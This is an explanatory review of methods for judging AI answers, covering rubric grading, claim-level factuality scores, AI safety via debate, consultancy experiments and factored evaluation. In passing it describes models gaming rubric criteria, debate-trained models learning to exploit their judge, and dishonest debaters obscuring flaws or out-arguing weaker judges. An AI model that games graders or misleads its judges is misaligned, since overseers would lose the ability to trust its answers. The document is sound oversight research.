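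Differences in leniency between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or on chance. No physician judged the same case twice, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of that 81.8% came from individual physicians judging inconsistently.

Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the user had left out relevant facts or phrased something ambiguously. They disagreed in 13.4% of cases where medicine had no settled answer, almost the same as the 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. The distinction between these kinds of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, but people who write test questions can act on it.

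All these verdicts concern 34 general criteria that recur across conversations. Most HealthBench criteria apply to only one conversation, as did 85% of the 41,180 that *Does the Citation Matter?* used. Physicians might agree more on a specific criterion, such as whether an answer says to stop the drug, than on a general one, but the data can't show whether they do.

The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that answers by GPT-4.1 and o3 scored higher than answers by physicians. The rubric's format may have contributed. About 70% of the criteria in the study of AI Overviews described content that an answer should include, so a longer answer has more chances to earn points. A physician who gives a patient only the two most urgent warnings will lose points for everything else on the list.

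### Do criteria help the grader?

Few experiments have given people the same AI answers with and without a rubric. Popp, Keck and colleagues, in *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, compared four judging formats but gave criteria to every participant. Twenty participants, five per format, judged eight short texts by four language models on qualities such as correctness, completeness and readability. Depending on the format, they rated each text on a scale, answered yes or no for each quality, compared every pair of texts, or picked the best and worst from sets of four.

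Rating took 26 minutes on average, yes-or-no answers 33, best–worst choices 38 and pairwise comparisons 61. GPT-4 ranked first in every format, but the order of the other models varied. Popp and colleagues estimate that telling the eight texts apart would take 13 participants with ratings and 160 with yes-or-no answers. That estimate is fragile because only five people used each format, but a yes-or-no answer carries less information than a point on a scale.

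*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), describes JudgmentBench, a 2026 study of legal tasks in which pairwise comparisons matched a reference ranking by quality far better than rubric scores did. The comparisons correlated with the ranking at 0.908, and the rubric scores at only 0.150. This result depends heavily on where the reference ranking came from, because one based on overall impressions would favour comparisons. Even so, the rubric correlation is low enough to suggest that the criteria missed most of what separated the better legal work from the worse.

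The accuracy of AI judges depends heavily on the quality of the rubric. Chen and colleagues cite a test in which crudely generated rubrics cut GPT-4o's accuracy at picking the better of two answers from 55.6% with no rubric to 42.9%. In another study, replacing model-written rubrics with human-written ones raised the accuracy of AI judges by an average of 27%. The model-written rubrics focused on format and length and neglected unstated requirements such as safety. A human grader who followed such a rubric closely would presumably make the same mistakes.

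### What the parts miss

An answer can mislead even when every claim in it is true. Suppose an answer to the Accutane question reads, "Some antibiotics can harm a fetus. Accutane is not an antibiotic." Both sentences are true, so the answer's FActScore would be 100%, but a patient could easily conclude from it that Accutane is safe in pregnancy.

That answer also leaves out the warning about birth defects, and checking the claims it does make can't reveal the omission. Min and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures precision (the share of stated facts that are right) but not recall (the share of relevant facts that the text states). A system can therefore raise its score by saying less. ChatGPT declined to write 14% of the biographies, and those refusals didn't lower its score.

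The score also depends on how the annotator splits the answer into claims. One annotator might split "Accutane is an acne antibiotic that can cause birth defects" into two claims, that Accutane is an acne antibiotic (false) and that it can cause birth defects (true), for a score of 50%. Another might find four: it is a drug, it treats acne, it is an antibiotic and it can cause birth defects. Three of those are true, so the score is 75%. *OpenFActScore* (2025), a later version of the method, still assumes that all facts matter equally, so padding an answer with trivial truths raises its score.

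Giving every claim equal weight treats them all as equally important, even if nobody intended that. An answer with 30 correct facts and the false claim that Accutane is safe in pregnancy would score 97%. Krishna and colleagues recognise this problem in their own method, but think it would be hard to measure importance in a way that suits every subject and reader.

Explicit weights make the judgement behind a score visible, but people can still disagree about it. In the invented rubric, Llama's answer wins because the instruction to stop the drug earns 7 points and the warning about fetal death earns 5. If the two weights were swapped, the physician's answer would win by 25 points to 23. A reader who sees only "83% against 77%" wouldn't know that the ranking depends on whether someone valued practical advice over a fuller account of the danger.

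Adding up the points also treats the criteria as independent, but some matter only if others are met. An answer that recommends the wrong drug could still earn points for stating that drug's dose correctly. Chen and colleagues describe research in which ignoring such links turned small grading errors into larger errors in training.

Gaps in a rubric do more harm when a model is trained on it, because the model can learn to meet the listed criteria without helping the patient. If the rubric gives points for telling users to see a doctor, the model may add that advice to every answer, even for minor problems such as chapped lips. It may also collect many easy points and never learn the hardest item. Chen and colleagues add that rubrics separate poor answers from acceptable ones better than good answers from excellent ones. Two answers that meet every criterion get the same score, so training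 can't favour the better one.

They also cite a proof that, for any fixed list of criteria, there is some possible goal with which the list's scores have no correlation. This rules out a single list that works for every possible goal, but it doesn't show that anyone has a goal for which a given list fails.

### Mending the list

The simplest way to catch omissions is to write a criterion for each thing the answer should include. If a criterion is "Warns of severe birth defects", an answer without that warning gets a "no" and loses 10 points. This works only for omissions that the person writing the criteria foresaw, so HealthBench's physicians had to think about each conversation separately. A longer list catches more omissions but takes longer to apply and gives more weight to completeness.

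Developers can handle the gravest errors separately from the summed score. Bologna and colleagues counted a whole answer as incorrect if one sentence was incorrect. A narrower rule could fail any answer that calls Accutane safe in pregnancy, regardless of its other points. Such a rule removes the absurd 97%, but someone must still decide which errors are grave enough to fail an answer.

A fixed rule for splitting answers can reduce disputes over where to cut, but it doesn't settle which cuts are right. *LongEval* cuts at every conjunction and punctuation mark, so all annotators judge the same pieces. This rule would keep "an acne antibiotic" whole, although it could be split into two claims, that the drug is an antibiotic and that it treats acne.

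An overall verdict can catch problems that grading the parts misses. After grading every criterion, the judge rereads the answer and scores it as a whole, much as Kahneman's interviewers did and as translators do under Error Span Annotation. The two true sentences about antibiotics would then pass the check of claims but fail the overall verdict. Developers should record the two results separately, because a large gap between them shows where the list needs work. However, the overall verdict brings back the weaknesses of scoring, including the need for a consistent standard and the influence of length and confidence. Asking for the verdict last encourages judges to look past length and confidence but doesn't guarantee that they will.

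Comparing answers can reveal criteria that nobody thought of in advance. Chen and colleagues describe a training method that compares answers from the current model with answers from a reference model and writes new criteria for the differences. Another method adds negative criteria when it detects that the model is exploiting the existing criteria to score higher. If the model starts telling everyone to see a doctor, for example, the new criterion could deduct points for needless referrals. An AI system writes the criteria in both methods, so people still need to check whether the criteria describe better answers or merely different ones.

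## Debate between two AI systems before a human judge

A list of criteria catches only the omissions that somebody foresaw. In debate, a second AI system looks for what is wrong with an answer and wins by finding it. If one system's answer about Accutane leaves out the danger to a fetus, its opponent can point this out to the judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) for questions so hard that people can't tell a good answer from a bad one without help.

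### The rules

The game has five steps:

1. Two AI systems see a question.
2. Each states an answer, and both may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
4. A person reads the exchange and decides which system said the most useful true things.
5. The winner gains what the loser loses, and training adjusts both systems to win more often.

Developers need the full debate only during training. Afterwards, a user can receive just the answer from step 2. People also don't have to judge every debate, because a reward model can learn to predict their verdicts.

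The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game. A system that calls Accutane safe in pregnancy has to answer every objection, while its opponent needs only one objection that the judge accepts. Irving and colleagues therefore want judges to let a debater win by exposing a single flaw, even if the other side made good points. If the claim is true, honesty is the best strategy for both systems, and training should lead them to adopt it. Irving and colleagues say only experiments can show whether the claim is true for a given kind of question and judge.

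### What a weak judge could settle

Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers, to argue that debate could let a judge answer questions far harder than the judge could answer alone. They replace the human judge with a program that must finish quickly, meaning its number of steps can't exceed some fixed power of the question's length. The problems such a program can solve alone form the class P.

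The class NP contains the problems for which the program can confirm a "yes" when given a proof. Filling in a huge sudoku grid may take a very long time, but checking a completed grid is quick. Direct judgement corresponds to NP because the AI system finds an answer and the judge only has to check it.

PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a limited amount of memory, however long it takes. The limit is again a fixed power of the question's length. One such problem is deciding who would win from a given position in the board game Go if both sides played perfectly and the number of moves were limited. Computer scientists generally believe that PSPACE contains much harder problems than NP does, though nobody has proved it.

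With H for the judge's verdict, q for the question, and x and y for statements by the two sides, the first steps from direct judgement to debate are

direct judgement: there is an x for which H(q, x) = yes

two statements: there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = yes

Each additional statement in the debate adds another "there is" or "for every". If debates can be longer for longer questions, debaters who play perfectly before the same weak judge can settle every problem in PSPACE.

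Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with an example about counting primes. Suppose one debater claims there are 173 primes below 1,024, when there are 172. It must also say how many lie in each half of the range, and it answers 97 and 76. The judge checks that these add up to 173. The upper half contains only 75 primes, so the opponent challenges that number, and the first debater has to split the upper half in the same way. After ten halvings, and ten additions by the judge, the debaters disagree about a single number. The judge can then settle the dispute by checking whether that number is prime, without counting the primes below 1,024.

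The proof assumes that both debaters play perfectly and that the judge makes no mistakes. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and don't expect real AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

### Alaska or Bali

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) gives an example of a debate in ordinary language, in which a person asks two systems where to go on holiday. One system, Red, suggests Alaska, and the other, Blue, suggests Bali. Red objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Blue replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Red can't think of a reply, so Blue wins.

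Someone who likes warm places might favour Bali at first, switch to Alaska because of the passport problem and return to Bali after learning about the express service. The debate leaves out the cost of the flights, the weather in January and much else. It follows only one path through the tree of possible arguments, so the result is good evidence for Bali only if Red raised its strongest objection.

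Irving and Askell think debate amplifies the judge's strengths or weaknesses. A judge who can follow arguments they couldn't have thought of may reach correct conclusions about subjects they know little about. But a judge who accepts anything that confirms a prejudice rewards the debater who appeals to it, and may end up more prejudiced than before. Their intuition is that debate might help judges above some threshold of ability and harm those below it.

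"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" (2019) proposed testing judges with human debaters, since AI systems couldn't yet debate well. For a fair test, the researchers must know the right answer, the wrong one must be plausible, and the debaters must know more than the judge. The judge must also be able to check some facts, but not to spot the liar by tone of voice or slow replies.

In an informal trial on computer science, a layperson watching the debate believed the liar because they had misunderstood the question. The honest debater didn't notice the misunderstanding, so he didn't correct it. In the next trial, Irving and Askell let a judge ask questions.

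### What debate adds to a comparison

If a debate stops after the opening answers, the judge is only comparing two answers. In most experiments, judges know that one of the two answers is right, and they could choose between them without hearing any arguments. Their accuracy without arguments therefore includes any benefit of comparing, and only the improvement over that accuracy is due to debate.

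In the only formal experiment in the original proposal, an honest computer program and a lying one debated which digit a handwritten image showed, and another program judged. The debaters saw the whole image but revealed only six of its pixels to the judge. With six random pixels and no debate, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the liar had to name a false digit before the debate, the honest side won on 88.9% of the images, but the judge then had to choose between only two digits instead of ten. When all ten remained possible and the liar could change its story, the honest side won on 74.4%. About half of the improvement therefore depended on narrowing the choice and holding the liar to one claim.

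Many later experiments use consultancy as a control. The judge again sees two answers, but only one adviser argues, and it is assigned at random to defend the right answer or the wrong one. The judge can usually ask the adviser questions. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) designed consultancy to represent a worst case of training on human verdicts, in which a model has learned to sound right whether or not it is.

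### Debates about unfamiliar stories

The early experiments with human judges used multiple-choice questions about science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 crowd workers 90 seconds to choose between two answers. All of them could skim the story. Some also saw short quotations that a writer had picked to support each answer, and others saw the quotations and a written argument for each answer.

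About half of the questions had a wrong answer that tempted both hurried readers and people who had read the whole story. On these questions, workers were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone. Quotations raised this to 73.3%, but adding arguments to the quotations didn't raise it further (71.7%).

The writers hadn't responded to each other, so Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). They selected the best 16 of 32 judges and gave them up to five minutes per judgement. Judges chose correctly 74.8% of the time when they saw the story and quotations, 72.8% when they also read the arguments, and 72.2% once they had read the counter-arguments. These differences could easily be due to chance. The remaining answers were wrong or abstentions.

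Michael and colleagues got a much better result from debate when they didn't let judges read the story. Their debaters, most of them students from New York University's debating team, could read it and show the judge short quotations marked as genuine. The judge could question them, and after each round stated how likely each answer was and decided whether to continue. The judge's score was

score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × number of extra rounds

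A judge who stopped immediately with 50% on each answer scored −1. One who assigned 90% probability to the right answer after three extra rounds scored about −0.30, while one who assigned it 1% scored below −6. Judges therefore did best by reporting their real confidence and stopping when they expected to learn little from another round.

Judges chose correctly in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. In 91% of debates, judges gave each answer a 45% to 55% chance of being correct before hearing any arguments, so without help they would have been close to guessing.

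Judges also saw quotations from a story they couldn't read, so argument doesn't account for all of the improvement from about 50% to 84%. Michael and colleagues had no group that saw only quotations, though quotations alone had helped the crowd workers in the study by Parrish and colleagues. Consultants could also quote the story, so debate's 10-point advantage over consultancy is better evidence that a second debater helps. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy months after the first debates, when some judges had more practice. This probably favoured consultancy, if it made any difference.

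When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate and consultancy worked equally well. Khan and colleagues had more success with language models in 2024, in experiments where the debaters could again read a text hidden from the judge. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports that human judges in those experiments reached up to 88% accuracy. Making the debaters more persuasive also helped the judges, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026).

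### Hearing both sides, or hearing them clash

A judge in a debate hears both sides and their rebuttals. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) helps separate the benefit of hearing both sides from the benefit of rebuttals by including a condition called double consultancy. In this condition the judge, a language model, reads a separate case for each answer, without rebuttals.

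| Format | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Double consultancy | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |

On easy questions, nearly all of debate's advantage over consultancy came from hearing both sides. On hard questions, hearing both sides added 5.3 points and rebuttal added another 3.7. In the same study, the judge was no more accurate after two turns of debate than after one. The judge thus benefited mainly from seeing the two cases together. Human judges might gain more from rebuttal, especially if they can ask questions.

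### Judges with strong opinions

People often have firm views about medicine, whereas readers of an unfamiliar story have no reason to prefer either answer. Rahman and colleagues chose 68 judges, half of whom accepted mainstream views about COVID-19 and half of whom were sceptical. The judges decided whether claims about the disease were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical masks. They gave a verdict before and after taking part in a debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, which had reference sources it could cite.

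Debate raised the share of correct verdicts from 63.2% to 70.1%. Consultancy barely changed it, from 61.4% to 60.0%, but this average combines large effects in opposite directions. The table shows honest and dishonest consultants separately, with percentages calculated from the results Rahman and colleagues report for smaller groups.

| What the judge heard | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
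| Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Consultant arguing for the truth | 61.9% | 83.9% |
| Consultant arguing for a falsehood | 60.9% | 37.4% |

An honest consultant helped judges far more than a debate did, because in a debate the judge also heard a case for the false answer. But a dishonest consultant misled judges about as much as an honest one helped them, so consultancy is useful only if the judge has some other reason to trust the consultant.

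Rahman and colleagues report that judges with mainstream views were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. For sceptical judges, the advantage was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance. Both groups improved on their first verdicts by about 7 points after a debate. The advantages differed because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptical judges more accurate.

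Judges were also less likely to be confidently wrong after a debate. On the Brier score, which penalises misplaced confidence and is 0 for a perfect judge, they averaged 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Someone who always reported 50% confidence would score 0.25, so even after debates the judges' confidence wasn't very informative.

Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people for a similar study of little-known technologies. They balanced the groups so that about half the participants began with a false general belief, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a more specific claim, with three turns each and at most 100 words per turn. Unlike debaters in most earlier studies, they had no access to text hidden from the judge.

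Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who each judged a debate alone, but fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy. The rise after debate is less impressive than it looks, because the judges began below chance. If the debate had only made them doubt their first opinion and guess, their accuracy would still have risen to about 50%. Judging from the percentages, there were 92 judges, and 53 were right afterwards. If all 92 had guessed, the split would have been at least that uneven about one time in six.

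Two other groups read the same kind of debate before discussing it with other people or with language models. Across all three groups, about 324 people in total, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, which is clearly above chance. Only about 80 people took part in consultancies, too few to be sure that debate worked better than consultancy. Carro and colleagues don't report a direct test of this difference for human judges.

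Judges' verdicts after a debate were more often correct when the judges were highly confident. In the groups that judged alone or went on to discuss the debate with others, 61.3% of all verdicts were correct, compared with 75.0% of those given with at least 85% confidence. Judges were that confident in only 27.6% of verdicts, so a developer who relied on those verdicts would need another way to settle the rest.

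### Language models as judges

Kenton and colleagues (2024) had weaker language models judge debates between stronger ones. Debate beat direct answering on some tasks but not others. Carro and colleagues summarise the study as finding no consistent advantage for debate when the judge could read everything the debaters could.

Their own results for language models are also mixed. After reading debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance. Models that already answer well also have less to gain than people who start near 50%.

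Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold a true or false general belief. Debate then raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 91.4% to 93.4% when the belief was true and lowered it from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was false. This is the amplification that Irving and Askell feared. But Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2% when it started with a false belief, so the amplification isn't inevitable. A belief written into a model's instructions may be harder to change than one a person holds.

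### When the assumptions fail

In the experiments with human judges, one of the two answers was always correct. Outside an experiment, both systems might wrongly say that Accutane is safe in pregnancy. A judge who had to name a winner would then reward the better-defended mistake, since a debate, like any comparison, ranks the answers without showing whether either is correct. The original rules offer some protection against this, because a system can win by giving a better answer or by showing that nobody can know the answer. This works only if one of the systems recognises the mistake, and developers often use two copies of the same model, which may both miss it.

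The honest side must also be able to defend its answer. Michael and colleagues found that in 46% of the wrong verdicts after human debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or quotation. They expect better debaters to make fewer such mistakes. But a better dishonest debater may also find stronger arguments for the wrong answer, so the honest side has to improve at least as fast. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues in which debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

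*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) presents its results as support for the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. However, the study used questions of opinion, and a model that argues best for what it believes will also argue well for its mistaken beliefs. Evidence from discussions between judges counts against the claim. Carro and colleagues had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss a debate they had read. A copy alone in holding the correct view abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while a copy alone in holding the wrong view abandoned it 17.7%. The pattern reversed in panels of different models.

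The judge must also be able to check some of what the debaters say. Irving and Askell point out that nobody can usefully debate the result of a coin toss if the judge will never see the coin. Debate helped judges much more in the study by Michael and colleagues, where they could rely on genuine quotations, than in the study by Carro and colleagues, where they had only the debaters' word. But the studies differ in too many other ways for us to conclude that the quotations were the reason. A patient could check a claim about Accutane's pregnancy warning by reading the leaflet that comes with the drug, but would struggle to check claims about how it affects a developing embryo. Debaters might also hide a mistake in an argument so complicated that nobody can find it, which is called the obfuscated arguments problem.

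Most of these experiments also tested debaters that had not been trained to win. A debater that trains against the same judge thousands of times may discover weaknesses in the judge that an untrained debater wouldn't. Carro and colleagues cite one 2026 study in which training through debate improved mathematical reasoning but also taught debaters to exploit the language model judging them. In another, debate training led to less reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task properly) than ordinary training on AI feedback.

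### Persuasion without an equal opponent

In June 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues reported that AI systems could out-persuade expert humans (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). They analysed 18,978 conversations. In most of them, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI system arguing for it, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had researched the policies in advance and could win cash prizes.

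The elite debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a chat about a non-political topic did, and the AI systems raised it by another 4.6 points. In a separate experiment, an AI system increased donations to Save the Children by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did. Among participants who answered again 5 to 10 months later, the effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

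Much of the AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they write. Their replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while elite debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than elite debaters who had practised against AI. Across the groups, the number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false.

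These conversations resemble consultancy more than debate, because only one side argued. The policies also had no correct answer, so the study couldn't test whether truth gives an advocate an advantage. A simple model shows why an equal opponent matters. Suppose that a judge starts undecided and that an argument shifts the log-odds, the scale of the Bradley–Terry model, towards the answer it supports:

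shift towards a true answer = s + t/2

shift towards a false answer = s − t/2

Here s is the speaker's skill and t is the advantage of defending the truth. In a debate between equally skilled speakers, the shifts pull in opposite directions, and the net shift towards the truth is

(s + t/2) − (s − t/2) = t

In debate, the debaters' skill cancels out, just as a judge's leniency does when the same judge scores both answers. If t is 0.85, the judge picks the true answer 70% of the time, whatever their skill. In consultancy, nothing offsets the consultant's skill, and the judge's average accuracy falls as the consultant improves.

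| Skill, s | Accuracy after debate | Accuracy after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 60% |
| 1 | 70% | 58% |
| 3 | 70% | 52% |

A highly skilled consultant convinces the judge of almost anything, so accuracy approaches the 50% set by the coin toss. Debate also loses its advantage if the speakers are unequal. When the liar's skill exceeds the honest debater's by 0.85, the judge is right only half the time. The finding that AI systems out-persuade experts is therefore a strong reason against letting one system argue alone or having a human debate one. It isn't direct evidence against debate between two equally capable systems, especially if the rules limit how much each may write.

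Judges who rarely notice false claims depend on the opposing debater to expose them. Making a false claim often takes fewer words than refuting it, so under an equal word limit a dishonest debater could make more claims than the opponent has room to answer. The rule that one exposed flaw can decide a debate would solve this if judges followed it, but the number of claims may sway them instead. In the first experiment by Parrish and colleagues, crowd workers became about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose an answer for every ten extra words in the argument for it, and 4.2 points more likely for every extra quotation.

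## Breaking one comparison into smaller questions

Many people can share the job of judging a debate, with each answering one small question and seeing little of the rest. This idea came from research on training AI systems for tasks too hard for one person to do or check.

### Iterated amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification, which trains a model on hard questions by combining answers to easier ones. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a simple version. A person answers a question with help from the model, and developers train the model to imitate that answer. Both steps then repeat with the improved model.

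Suppose a person is advising a patient on contraception while she takes Accutane. The person asks the model three smaller questions, such as how long the drug stays in the body, and combines the answers. If the training works, the model can then give equally good advice alone. In the next round, the person can ask it harder questions, because each of its answers can now replace three simpler ones. After five rounds, one answer can replace 3⁵, or 243, simple ones.

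Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei showed that a model could learn complex behaviour this way in algorithmic tasks. Such tasks often split neatly into parts, but it was unclear whether people could split open-ended questions as well.

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, began testing this with people. In late 2018, it had groups of 7 to 10 participants divide up reading questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam. They usually had 90 seconds for each piece. Questions that take one person 5–10 minutes took at least one to two hours when a group split them. Ought thought participants could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time, but each experiment lasted only an hour.

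### From splitting the task to splitting the comparison

In March 2019 Ought switched to factored evaluation, in which people divide up the work of judging an answer instead of writing one. For example, a participant decides whether "dog" or "cat" is the better answer to a question about the nouns in a sentence, instead of listing the nouns.

Ought had several reasons for the change. If an expert or an AI system can already write a good answer, people don't need to assemble one from pieces, and checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Comparisons are also more useful for training, because a model can imitate an assembled answer but can't learn from it how much worse a different answer would be.

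In Ought's experiment, a judge had to decide what a reviewer for the music website Pitchfork thought of an album. Two experts had read the whole review. One gave an honest answer, while the other tried to convince the judge of a plausible wrong one. The judge could read at most 650 characters, roughly a hundred words, and ask the experts up to six questions before choosing. The experts could not misquote the review or lie about where a quotation came from.

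Both experts answered each of the judge's questions, and a different judge decided which of the two answers was honest. That judge worked under the same limits and could ask more questions, with other judges comparing the answers. The comparisons formed a tree with the original one at its root. A branch ended when a judge chose without asking anything.

Suppose the honest expert says the reviewer likes the album, and the malicious one says the reviewer finds it dull. The first judge asks which sentence best sums up the reviewer's opinion. The honest expert quotes praise from the last paragraph, and the malicious expert quotes a complaint that the second half drags. A second judge, who sees only this question and the two quotations, asks whether the reviewer goes on to soften the complaint. A third judge can settle that by reading the next sentence. The third judge's verdict helps the second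 judge choose a quotation, and that choice helps the first judge choose an answer.

By its 2019 update, Ought had not shown that judges could reliably pick the honest answer this way. It had expected participants to discover good strategies by trying to win, but many of their strategies suited only these rules and these reviews. Some judges asked the experts for evidence for each claim, and others asked what procedure to use to decide. Ought considered none of the strategies sufficient.

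The trees also grew very large. If every judge asks all six questions, three levels contain 6 + 36 + 216 = 258 subquestions. In what Ought calls an extreme example, one tree ran for more than two months without a verdict at the root. By then it had 42 subquestions, and 22 participants had worked on 195 assignments. Ought could not tell whether a strategy worked if the trees never finished.

### Following one branch

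Ought's remedy was Most Interesting Branch, a version of the game in which the two experts agree to explore one path down the tree and accept each other's answers everywhere else. In a tree with three levels, judges have to settle three subquestions instead of 258.

This makes factored evaluation very similar to debate. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras) describes a debate as a tree that both debaters understand in full, while the human verifies just one path through it. One path is enough if the honest debater knows which part is wrong at each step, as in the earlier example of counting primes.

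In this method, the comparison sets the question of whether A or B is the better answer. Decomposition breaks that question into parts small enough for someone who can read only 650 characters, and debate selects the part worth that person's time.

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates that a team at OpenAI built around the same idea in late 2019. The team used physics puzzles and wanted judges to find the right answer within ten minutes more than 90% of the time. In free-form debates, dishonest debaters often dodged questions and steered the discussion away from their weak points. The team therefore had both debaters break their arguments into short claims and object to each other's claims. One disputed objection became the subject of the next round, and whoever won the last round won the debate.

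However, taking a claim out of its context can make it ambiguous. In an example from the team, a dishonest debater says there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The debater then claims that five of them are up to 10, when only four are, and supports this by saying that two lie "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, the two primes are 5 and 7, but 5 is also one of the three primes up to 5, so the total counts it twice. If "between" excludes 5, there is only one prime, 7. The debater can switch between these meanings depending on which part the opponent attacks.

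Barnes and colleagues addressed this with cross-examination. The opponent questions a copy of the debater. The copy is taken from earlier in the debate, so it doesn't know which part of the argument is now under attack. A debater who keeps changing what their words mean will eventually contradict a copy, and the opponent can show this to the judge. Developers can copy an AI system, but in trials with people a teammate has to stand in for the copy.

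### Judging single steps of an argument

Ought then tested a simpler design without interactive questions, described in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020). An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations. A second expert added quotations that might undermine each step.

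Each participant saw one step and rated how likely the claim was to be true given its support, from 0% to 100%. At least four people judged each step. Ought accepted a claim only if every step seemed valid.

| What participants judged | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
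| The claim with subclaims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Splitting the argument into subclaims appears to help slightly, but Ought says its results don't show whether the last two rows really differ. For each row, Ought also chose how to combine the judgements after seeing the data. Two other ways of combining them gave 59% and 55% instead of 69%. Rejecting every claim would have been right 51% of the time.

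The results depended so much on these choices because participants disagreed widely about the same step. The average probability they gave a step was usually above 50%, even when the claim was false. Participants didn't choose between rival answers, so we can't tell from this test whether comparisons would have increased agreement.

Small pieces also left out context that a judge needed. One false claim said that a film was about high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids" and "brats", which could describe teenagers. Other parts of the review showed that they were young adults, but the second expert could use only 200 characters of quotation, which was too little to explain this. In eight of the nine false claims that passed under one set of rules, judges had overlooked missing evidence. True claims also failed when a reviewer's opinion emerged from two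 whole paragraphs and no short quotation captured it.

All of this makes the test weak evidence about longer arguments. Ought's employees wrote the claims and chose ones that suited small trees, yet participants accepted fewer than half of the true claims.

### Comparing summaries of parts of a book

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes an OpenAI project that split up the writing of novel summaries rather than the comparison between them. A language model based on GPT-3 summarised short sections of a book, then summarised those summaries, and continued until it had a summary of the whole book. People wrote example summaries and chose between summaries the model wrote, and OpenAI trained a reward model on their choices.

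Suppose a novel has 100,000 words and each summary is a tenth as long as its source. The model summarizes 200 sections of 500 words each, which gives 10,000 words of summaries. It divides these into 20 pieces and summarizes them in 1,000 words, then divides those into two pieces and summarizes them to get a final summary of 100 words. Someone comparing two summaries of any piece has to read only 500 words and the two summaries.

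Wu and colleagues report that people could judge summaries quickly without having read the books. Ought's experiment had no practical success of this kind, but in Wu and colleagues' task the order of the text already suggests where to divide it.

The final summaries matched the quality of human ones for only about 5% of books. A person who checks a later summary against earlier ones can't see what the earlier ones left out. If a sentence in chapter 2 reveals the murderer and the first summary omits it, two later summaries may both seem faithful to that person. Wu and colleagues have some evidence that the summaries kept useful information, because another model did competitively on an established test when it used them to answer questions about books.

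### How errors add up

Small questions are easier to answer, but a verdict that depends on many of them can still be unreliable. If a judge is right about each step 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance of getting ten steps right is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

Several people can judge each step and vote. Ought turned to voting because even skilled participants sometimes misread a question or a text. The table shows how often every step is judged correctly.

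| Number of steps | One judge per step | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 60% | 93% | 99% |
| 50 | 8% | 70% | 94% |

Voting is very effective against independent mistakes, though it takes three or five times as much work. It can't correct an error that most judges share. If a quotation is so misleading that each judge has only a 40% chance of being right, a majority vote of three judges is right 35% of the time, and a vote of five is right 32% of the time. The judges who overlooked missing evidence in Ought's film test may have shared an error in this way, because they all saw the same incomplete quotations.

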